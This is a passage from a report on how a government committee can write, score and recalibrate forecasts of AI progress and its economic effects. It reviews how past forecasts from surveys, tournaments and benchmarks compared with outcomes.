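| Use, near | Will generative AI assist at least 15% of US work hours in 2028? | The St. Louis Fed's study, or a similar one that a named panel picks |
| Effect, near | By the end of 2029, will three companies with five or fewer full-time employees each report a valuation of at least $10 billion? | Company announcements, checked by the auditor |
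| Effect, distant | Will US output per hour grow by more than 5% a year on average from 2031 to 2035? | The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first published figures |

The thresholds are only examples. A committee should set its own at levels its members disagree about, because they will learn very little from a question to which everyone answers 2%.

All of these questions except the last adapt ones that the Forecasting Research Institute put to its expert panel, LEAP. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* reproduces the wording of the work-hours question, which names the St. Louis Fed study and lets an appointed panel choose a similar one. Without this fallback, if the survey stopped or changed its method before the deadline, the committee would have to drop the question or pick a replacement after seeing the results. The question about tiny companies comes from the institute's *What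 Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching that point by the end of 2032. It is a good question about effects because anyone can count the companies.

Some forecasts of AI's effects need a baseline for comparison. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall to 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. But according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, they also expected a fall to 59.2% if progress is slow, presumably because the population is ageing. A fall to 59% would therefore not be evidence that AI was transforming work. The expected effect of rapid rather than slow AI progress is the gap of about four points between the two forecasts.

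Decision analysts check a question by imagining a clairvoyant who can see every fact about the future but won't make judgements. If the clairvoyant would have to ask what the question means, the question isn't ready. Murphy and colleagues report a LEAP question about whether AI will solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems. It would fail this test unless it came with a rule for how much help is substantial.

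Precise definitions can still leave room for argument. For a pilot survey in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute wanted to ask whether AI progress would become three times as fast. They asked whether "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This is much more precise than "three times as fast", but participants' written reasons suggested that some still understood the question differently. A committee can find such problems with little effort by giving a draft question to two people who disagree about AI and asking how each would resolve it under a few invented outcomes.

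No list of questions fully captures "comparable to the industrial revolution", so the committee should decide now which combinations of answers would count as transformation. It should also record each member's direct probability of transformation by 2035, so that the measurable questions don't replace the one the minister asked.

### Near-term questions that should change minds

Nobody can score a forecast for 2035 until the deadline, so the committee also needs questions whose answers will arrive sooner and should move the long-term view. For each one, members say in advance what they would believe after a yes and after a no. Their answers must fit together:

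P(L) = P(N) × P(L | N) + (1 − P(N)) × P(L | not N)

L is the long-term event, N is the near-term one, and P(L | N) is the probability of L if N happens. Suppose a member gives L, transformation by 2035, a 30% chance and N, the 160-hour result by 2027, a 40% chance. If the member would raise the forecast for L to 45% if N happens, they must lower it to 20% if N doesn't, since 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%. A member who would go up to 45% if N happens but stay at 30% if it doesn't is counting only the evidence for L. A skeptic who would lower the forecast if N doesn't happen but leave it unchanged if N does is making the same mistake in the other direction.

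METR's pilot shows which near-term questions are worth asking. Its eight experts gave the threefold acceleration a median chance of 20%, and its ten superforecasters gave it 8%. When METR told both groups to assume that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%, closing most of the gap. Both groups said they would learn little if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected that to happen by 2027.

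Under the formula, if a member is 90% sure of a result, seeing it can raise a 20% forecast to no more than 22% (0.20/0.90). Only a failure would be very informative. A committee that fills its list with milestones everyone expects will therefore record successes for years without learning much about 2035.

The pilot had only 18 participants, who differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, so its medians are fragile. The superforecasters' median probability for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in one year, was below 0.5%, while the experts' medians were all above 18%. The gap remained even when participants assumed a threefold acceleration, so no question about capabilities would settle the disagreement. A committee with a similar split needs near-term questions about effects, such as how quickly a new capability changes a company's staffing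 or a country's electricity use.

### How wording changes answers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

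This is odd, because an occupation seems to consist of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In both questions, researchers were told to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The gap also appeared in 2022 and in the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which researchers put the 50% date for occupations 122 years away.

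Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they point out that the two sets of questions differed in other ways. Only the researchers asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. An official can truthfully quote 2047 to sound urgent or 2116 to sound calm.

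The form of the answer also affects the forecast. The researchers asked half the participants for the probability of a milestone by given years, and the other half for the year in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that can do every task, the first group's 50% point was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year change in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a change that many readers took as news about AI. The two surveys were still comparable because the researchers used the same mix of forms in each. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so a committee should use both, report both sets of results and keep the wording the same in every round.

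The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a study that found a much larger effect. Researchers asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. In a follow-up, they showed respondents some probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller.

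The researchers changed both the format and the examples, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Each version could also have skewed answers in its own direction. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% because it looks like the smallest normal percentage, while someone who has just read about lightning may feel obliged to name a number bigger than 300,000. An employee of the institute, commenting personally, predicted a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to the subject or to probabilities. That prediction is plausible, but it is not a finding of the study.

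For rare events, then, a committee should ask in both formats and show each member both answers. If someone has written 2% and 1 in 100,000, the chair can ask which they meant. It also helps to express every risk out of the same total, such as 100,000. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may take 1 in 700 for a greater risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number.

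### The LEAP scenario question

The Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI progress (slow, moderate and rapid) and asked its LEAP panel what percentage of panellists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. When the institute released the first LEAP results in November 2025, its announcement reported the predicted shares as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, stating that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

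Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement post found two mistakes. The post had left out the words "best match", so a reader might think that everything in the rapid scenario had to come true. More seriously, it had presented predicted shares of a vote as probabilities. One commenter compared this with an election forecast, in which a candidate predicted to win 55% of the vote may have a much better than 55% chance of winning.

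An invented expert shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, 85% of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, 15% will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is then

0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 15% = 29%

So the expert's honest answer to the institute's question is 29%, although they think rapid progress has only a 20% chance. They think the vote will be either 85% or 15%, not 29%. If the institute scored answers by the size of the error instead of its square, the best answer would be 15%.

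The institute corrected the announcement and the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. This matches the question, but the probabilities still can't be recovered, because nobody knows how many participants misread the question as asking for their own view. The mistake affected one question out of 18 and doesn't discredit the rest of the survey. It does show that a careful team can easily misreport its own question, and that publishing the exact wording is useful, because outsiders could not have found the problem without it.

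There was a good reason for the unusual design. In 2030, people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, and a vote gives the institute something it can score. A committee can have both a direct answer and a scoreable one by asking three questions:

1. What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
2. What is the probability that most panellists will say it was?
3. If progress is rapid, what share of the panel will say so?

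For its 2026 question about AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute used the second form, the probability that more than half of the panel would agree. But its summary describes the standard for AGI in two ways. The main text sets it at the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks, while a footnote describes it as "top human performance" on the vast majority of tasks, which is harder to reach. Whoever writes the committee's report should copy the question in full wherever the number appears.

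### Scoring the answers

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some papers, such as *Calibration in Context* (2026), add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question. An auditor comparing two sources needs to know which version each one uses.

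The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = average of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower is again better. Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score this is easy to show. If someone believes p but reports q, the score they should expect is

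p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the reported probability, and the squared term is zero only when q equals p. An adviser who exaggerates to get attention, or who stays close to 50% to avoid blame, should therefore expect a worse score.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for rare events. Suppose a disaster happens after one adviser gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.9998, which are almost the same, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. Someone who said 0% would get an infinite logarithmic score, and no later forecasts could make up for it. The logarithmic score is better for questions about catastrophe, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% could change a policy, but one careless answer can outweigh all the others, so a committee may as well calculate both.

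A single score doesn't reveal why a forecaster did badly. In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the Brier score into three parts, according to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013):

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, the auditor groups together forecasts that gave the same probability.

- **Reliability** is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and how often its events happened. Despite the name, it measures miscalibration, so a lower figure is better.
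- **Resolution** is the average squared gap between how often each group's events happened and how often all the events happened. It is high when a forecaster can separate likely events from unlikely ones.
- **Uncertainty** is o(1 − o), where o is the share of all the events that happened. It depends only on the events and is greatest when half of them happen.

The averages for reliability and resolution weight each group by the number of forecasts in it. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) shows that the split follows from ordinary rules for variance. The squared error is the sum of miscalibration (reliability) and the variation in outcomes among events with the same forecast. That variation equals the total variation (uncertainty) minus the part the forecasts explain (resolution).

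Suppose an adviser gives each of ten events a 20% chance, and five of them happen. The five that happened each add (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, and the five that didn't each add 0.2², or 0.04. The average is 0.34. The adviser said 20% when the events happened 50% of the time, so the miscalibration is (0.2 − 0.5)², or 0.09. Resolution is zero because every event got the same forecast, and uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Two other advisers forecast the same events:

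| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for all ten | 0.09 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| 50% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 80% for five, of which four happen, and 20% for five, of which one happens | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

The adviser who said 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone choose between the events, so an auditor shouldn't reward calibration alone. A forecaster beats the uncertainty figure only if their resolution is larger than their miscalibration, which is true only of the last adviser.

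Ten events is also a very small sample. Even if the first adviser's 20% had been exactly right and the events were independent, luck would have produced an average miscalibration of 0.016 (0.2 × 0.8/10), and five or more events would have happened about 3% of the time. A miscalibration of 0.09 is therefore fairly strong evidence that this adviser's forecasts were too low, provided the events were independent.

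### When ten questions count as two

Forecasting questions about AI are rarely independent. If a new training method makes agents much better at long projects, AI may reach the milestones for software, legal research, customer service and hacking in the same year. A forecaster who didn't foresee the method will be wrong about all four because of one mistake.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a breakthrough, and each of ten milestones has an 80% chance of happening with it and a 5% chance without it. The overall chance for each milestone is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5%, which is 20%, so an adviser who says 20% ten times is perfectly calibrated. But the chance that five or more happen is about 20%, compared with 3% for independent events, so that outcome would be only weak evidence against the adviser.

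The formula for the effective number of independent opinions also works for questions. The correlation between any two of these outcomes is about 0.56, so the ten questions count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.56), or roughly 1.6, independent questions. Adding more milestones that depend on the same breakthrough would hardly help, because the total would stay below two however many were added.

In a year when AI advances all arrive early, someone who predicted this will score very well on thirty questions, though they may have made only one lucky guess. The auditor should therefore sort questions by their main cause before scoring them, publish a score for each group, and judge the strength of the evidence by the number of groups rather than the number of questions. This protects forecasters of fast and slow progress equally. A committee can also write questions with different causes, such as whether a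 power line opens on time, whether a court allows a use of AI, and whether nurses keep using a system after its trial. Spreading questions over many years also helps, since no single breakthrough explains all of them.

### Recalibrating without overcorrecting

A committee that knows its past errors can adjust its new forecasts. The crude method is to replace each forecast with the rate at which similar past forecasts came true. In the worked example, every 20% forecast would become 50%, based on only ten events.

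A safer method mixes the old forecast with the record:

adjusted forecast = (m × stated probability + n × observed rate)/(m + n)

n is the number of past events, and m is the number of events the committee would need to see before trusting the record as much as its own judgement. If m is 20, the ten independent events raise a forecast from 20% to 30%. If the events all shared one cause and count as only 1.6, the forecast rises to just 22%. The choice of m is a judgement, so the committee should make it before looking at the scores.

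Forecasters may be too timid, giving 70% to things that happen 85% of the time and 30% to things that happen 15% of the time. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews research showing that people avoid probabilities near 0 and 1, and that this can carry over into the average of their forecasts. The usual remedy, called extremising, moves the average further from 50%. For example, raising the odds to the power of 1.5 turns 70% into 78%.

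Forecasters may instead lean in one direction, expecting AI to move too slowly or too quickly. Extremising makes this worse. It would have changed the adviser's 20% forecasts to 11%, even though half of those events happened. To detect a lean, the auditor should first restate every question so that "yes" means faster progress. Otherwise, someone who gives 20% to "AI will pass the test" and 80% to "AI will fail the test" will look balanced, even though both answers make the same mistake.

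An adjustment can also correct an error that members have already corrected themselves. If their forecasts were too low in 2025 and they noticed and raised them in 2026, an adjustment based on the 2025 record will push the new forecasts too high. The committee can guard against this by calculating the adjustment from older questions and testing it on newer ones. If the newer scores don't improve, it should not adjust the forecasts. Either way, it should publish the unadjusted figures so that readers can see how much the adjustment changed each forecast.

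### Schedules and logs

Forecasts go out of date quickly. In the spring of 2026 the institute asked LEAP panellists how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. METR published a result of just over three hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Panellists who answered after that had newer evidence available than those who answered earlier, so every entry in a committee's log needs a date.

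Members can reasonably update their forecasts every three months, and also within two weeks of any event the committee named in advance, such as a new METR result or a law that restricts large data centres. Fixed dates stop members from updating only when the news suits them. The log should include the old and new probabilities, the reason for the change and what would reverse it. "No change" is a useful entry if the member has looked at the new evidence. LEAP collected 1.7 million words of such explanations in its first three rounds, so a committee with many members will need someone to summarise them.

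The scoring rule has to account for updates. Suppose a member gives an event a 20% chance for 300 days, raises this to 95% for the last 65 days of the year, and the event happens at the end. Scoring only the final forecast gives an excellent 0.0025. Averaging the score over every day gives 0.53, which better reflects what the minister was told for most of the year.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also distorts the results. "Will AI do this by 2030?" can resolve as yes in 2027, but it can't resolve as no until the deadline. If the auditor scores only the questions settled by 2027, all the long-range ones will be yeses, and even a perfectly calibrated committee will seem to have expected too little of AI. The auditor can avoid this by grouping questions that share a deadline and scoring them after it passes. Questions that close each year give the committee feedback in the meantime.

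### Government forecasting platforms

Governments already have experience with this kind of record-keeping, which they took up partly because vague words can do damage. Before the Bay of Pigs, a military review led by General David Gray gave the invasion plan a "fair chance". *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* reports that Gray meant it would probably fail, and later thought the imprecise wording had contributed to the disaster.

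From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, paid five university teams to compete in four large forecasting tournaments. The Good Judgment Project won so clearly that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years, according to Collins in *Better forecasting*. The project averaged many forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%.

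In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 of the tournament forecasts into broad categories like those intelligence analysts use, such as "likely" and "very likely". The rounded forecasts were less accurate. So a member who says 35% instead of "unlikely" usually gives the reader useful information, at least on questions like those in the tournaments, which mostly concerned events within a year or so. It is much less certain that anyone can usefully distinguish 35% from 40% in forecasts for 2035.

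The US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market for about ten years, until 2020. That year Britain started Cosmic Bazaar, a platform on which officials from many departments forecast world events. RAND runs a public platform, the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Such a platform could give an AI committee forecasts from hundreds of people who don't attend its meetings and so can't be swayed by whoever speaks first. But the American market had little influence on the reports that leaders read. To help ensure the forecasts are used, the official who must make the decision should help choose the questions, and the committee should show the platform's forecast next to its own in its papers and explain any large difference.

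### AI forecasters as another voice

AI systems can now supply forecasts as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above them on the market questions.

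For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 41% of the time, so the data don't show which is more accurate. They don't show that the two are equal either, though the institute said its results were more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute had compared improving machines with a "frozen" human baseline. The superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone, and had updated them little, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The institute had to adjust statistically for the two-year gap, and it admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying the market prices they were shown, since an earlier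 model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection about the baseline is correct. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn of 2026.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the copying question and found that the superforecasters had been shown market prices too. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the day the forecasts were due, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest to beating the market price. Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August without any change in their forecasts, because the scale depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is. An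 auditor should not compare ForecastBench scores from different dates.

Newer contests with human forecasters support the claim of parity. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly runs contests between its professional forecasters and AI systems on the same live questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by 20 points per question. *Not So Fast* cited this large lead, but by September 2026 Wilson (2026) had reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that it was down to 1.25 points in the spring contest. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reported a summer lead of 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best models could not compete with the best people, but now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters,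 but the contest results support this view.

Most of this evidence concerns questions with answers in weeks or months, but the committee's hardest questions are about 2035, have no market price and are often conditional, such as "if the government licenses large models, will progress slow?" Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the things researchers still need to test.

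The missing market price may matter a great deal. Dominus reports that the institute's own simple test models scored 68.1 on market questions when given the price and 51.5 without it. Answering 50% every time would score 50. Those models could not search for news, so specialised systems should do better, but a system that scores well with a price may not score well without one.

For now, a committee can treat an AI forecaster as an extra member without a vote. The AI gives its estimate and reasons before the discussion, but the secretary shows them to the members only after they have written down their own. The auditor scores the AI's forecasts separately. The committee should not rely solely on a model from a company that the policy would affect. The AI can also forecast hundreds of near-term questions that the members have no time for. When its estimate differs from the members' by 20 points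 or more, the question is a good candidate for the next meeting's agenda.

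## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Since 2022, most groups of forecasters have underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow and how much AI companies would earn. But forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on national output and employment by now have been right. A committee using this record to correct its own forecasts should treat these results separately, because they call for different corrections.

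### The 2022 tournament

In the summer and autumn of 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes for the 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

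Three of the AI questions were about scores on benchmarks, or standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
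|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four occurring would be about 0.2% under the experts' forecasts and about 0.003% under the superforecasters', a ratio of about 65. The real ratio is much smaller because better language models raised all four scores, so someone who failed to foresee those models would have missed on every question.

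Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, which could easily be chance. One reason may be that the superforecasters' caution about new technology hurt their accuracy on AI but helped it on the climate questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

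Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the participants' median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, a committee can calculate both rules' forecasts in a few minutes and should have a reason whenever its own forecast differs.

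The institute also checked whether forecasters' short-run accuracy was related to their beliefs about long-run dangers, such as the chance of human extinction by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, a modest link could have gone undetected, but the tournament currently provides no evidence that either optimists or pessimists about extinction deserve more trust.

An earlier contest on AI progress showed the same pattern. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks through Hypermind, a forecasting company. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that after a year, the actual scores were far higher than most forecasters had thought likely. Steinhardt then made forecasts too. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Steinhardt and the crowd on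 Metaculus were the best calibrated by the second year, while Hypermind's superforecasters still underestimated progress by the widest margins.

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and judged them "just right" overall.

### Forecasts for 2025

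Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress for AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Most worked or had studied in AI, usually for no more than five years, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Starting value | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
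|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
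| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These enthusiasts forecast benchmark scores well, though their forecast for SWE-bench was too high. Their forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but this was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made after it was about 10% too high, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

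Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On SWE-bench, 87% of these ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58% did. Participants were therefore much too confident about revenue, even though most expected rapid progress.

Participants who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. As in the 2022 tournament, short-run results didn't show whose long-run view was better. Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect transformative AI to arrive late if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it.

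### LEAP's forecasts

The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel did worse on comparable questions. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Todd was more optimistic than most panellists, but AI reached about 40% by the end of 2025 (Epoch AI's result was 40.7%) and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel had therefore expected a lower score at the end of 2026 than AI achieved a year earlier.

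The panel missed by about as much on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

The experts were wrong about the score, but it is only weak evidence that AI made five years' progress in programming in a few weeks. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, each of the four best models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. If the 15 problems were a random sample of similar ones, a score of five would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15 problems.

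Todd writes that most people expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks on METR's time horizon measure by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. The published medians were slightly higher, with experts forecasting 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5 at an 80% success rate. METR's May result of 3 hours 6 minutes was still slightly below both forecasts, with more than seven months left in the year.

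The experts' longer forecast for the same measure looks weaker. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave AI an even chance of managing eight-hour tasks by 2030. The measure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching 3.4 hours by December required 1.2 doublings in eight months. They allowed four years for the next 1.2 doublings, from 3.4 hours to eight. The answers come from separate questions, so their medians needn't match exactly, but a gap this large suggests that many panellists accepted the recent trend and then assumed it would almost stop.

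### Mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. Todd reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a major open problem was about 2054. The question gave the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize, as an example. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on the flow of fluids, as recounted by Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

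The solution came about 28 years before the researchers' median date of 2054, but that median is compatible with some chance of a solution by 2026. If they thought a solution was equally likely in every year that began without one, a median 30 years away implies a chance of about 2.3% a year, or 4% by September 2026. On that assumption, the result was a large surprise, but it doesn't prove that the researchers' method was worthless.

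Other groups gave earlier dates. Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Only 17 people forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024). Their median date was December 2035, and they gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. But the question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so it may stay open for years after the event most people had in mind. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

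Some people expected too much. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, which none did. *2025 in AI predictions* records this miss and a correct prediction by the AI critic Gary Marcus that no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of that year. But a good record on one kind of question doesn't guarantee a good record on another, and Marcus did less well on mathematics. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

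Todd's own mistake was to expect a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas, though some gap remains. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026 AI had solved ten of FrontierMath's 49 open problems, five alone and five with human mathematicians. Two of the ten were among the nine problems in the two most important categories. That success rate would have been extraordinary in 2024, but it is much lower than the 94% on FrontierMath's questions with known answers.

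*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) suggests a higher success rate. It reviewed papers whose authors had made substantial use of AI and found 717 records of named open problems, of which only 103 remained open and 93 were partly resolved. But mathematicians rarely write papers about problems they failed to solve, so the list of 49, which includes the failures, is a better guide to AI's success rate.

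### The groups that were too optimistic

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would take six months took six to 18.

If a forecast takes three times as long as promised, the error is small when the forecast was for a few months but much more serious when it was for five years, which would turn into 15. The rule also leaves out how much the leaders' claims vary. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. At that point, the best AI still failed more than a quarter of OSWorld's simple computer tasks. Dario Amodei forecast AI "broadly better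 than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and that deadline is still a year away.

Todd also scored some of his own forecasts, and he may be biased because he had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. He did not score himself entirely favorably, though. He reports two misses among his formal forecasts, both of which predicted slower progress than occurred. One reason he gives is that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he had often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. This comparison works only for low scores, because a score of 60% can't double.

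### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a useful test of an aggressive forecast because it contains many dated figures. It describes AI fully automating programming and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later stressed that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

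In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had co-written the AI 2027 scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The revenue forecast was slightly low, at $18 billion a year for OpenAI when the actual figure was about $20 billion.

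At 65% of the forecast pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become about 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become about 51. The advance from automated programming to superintelligence would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

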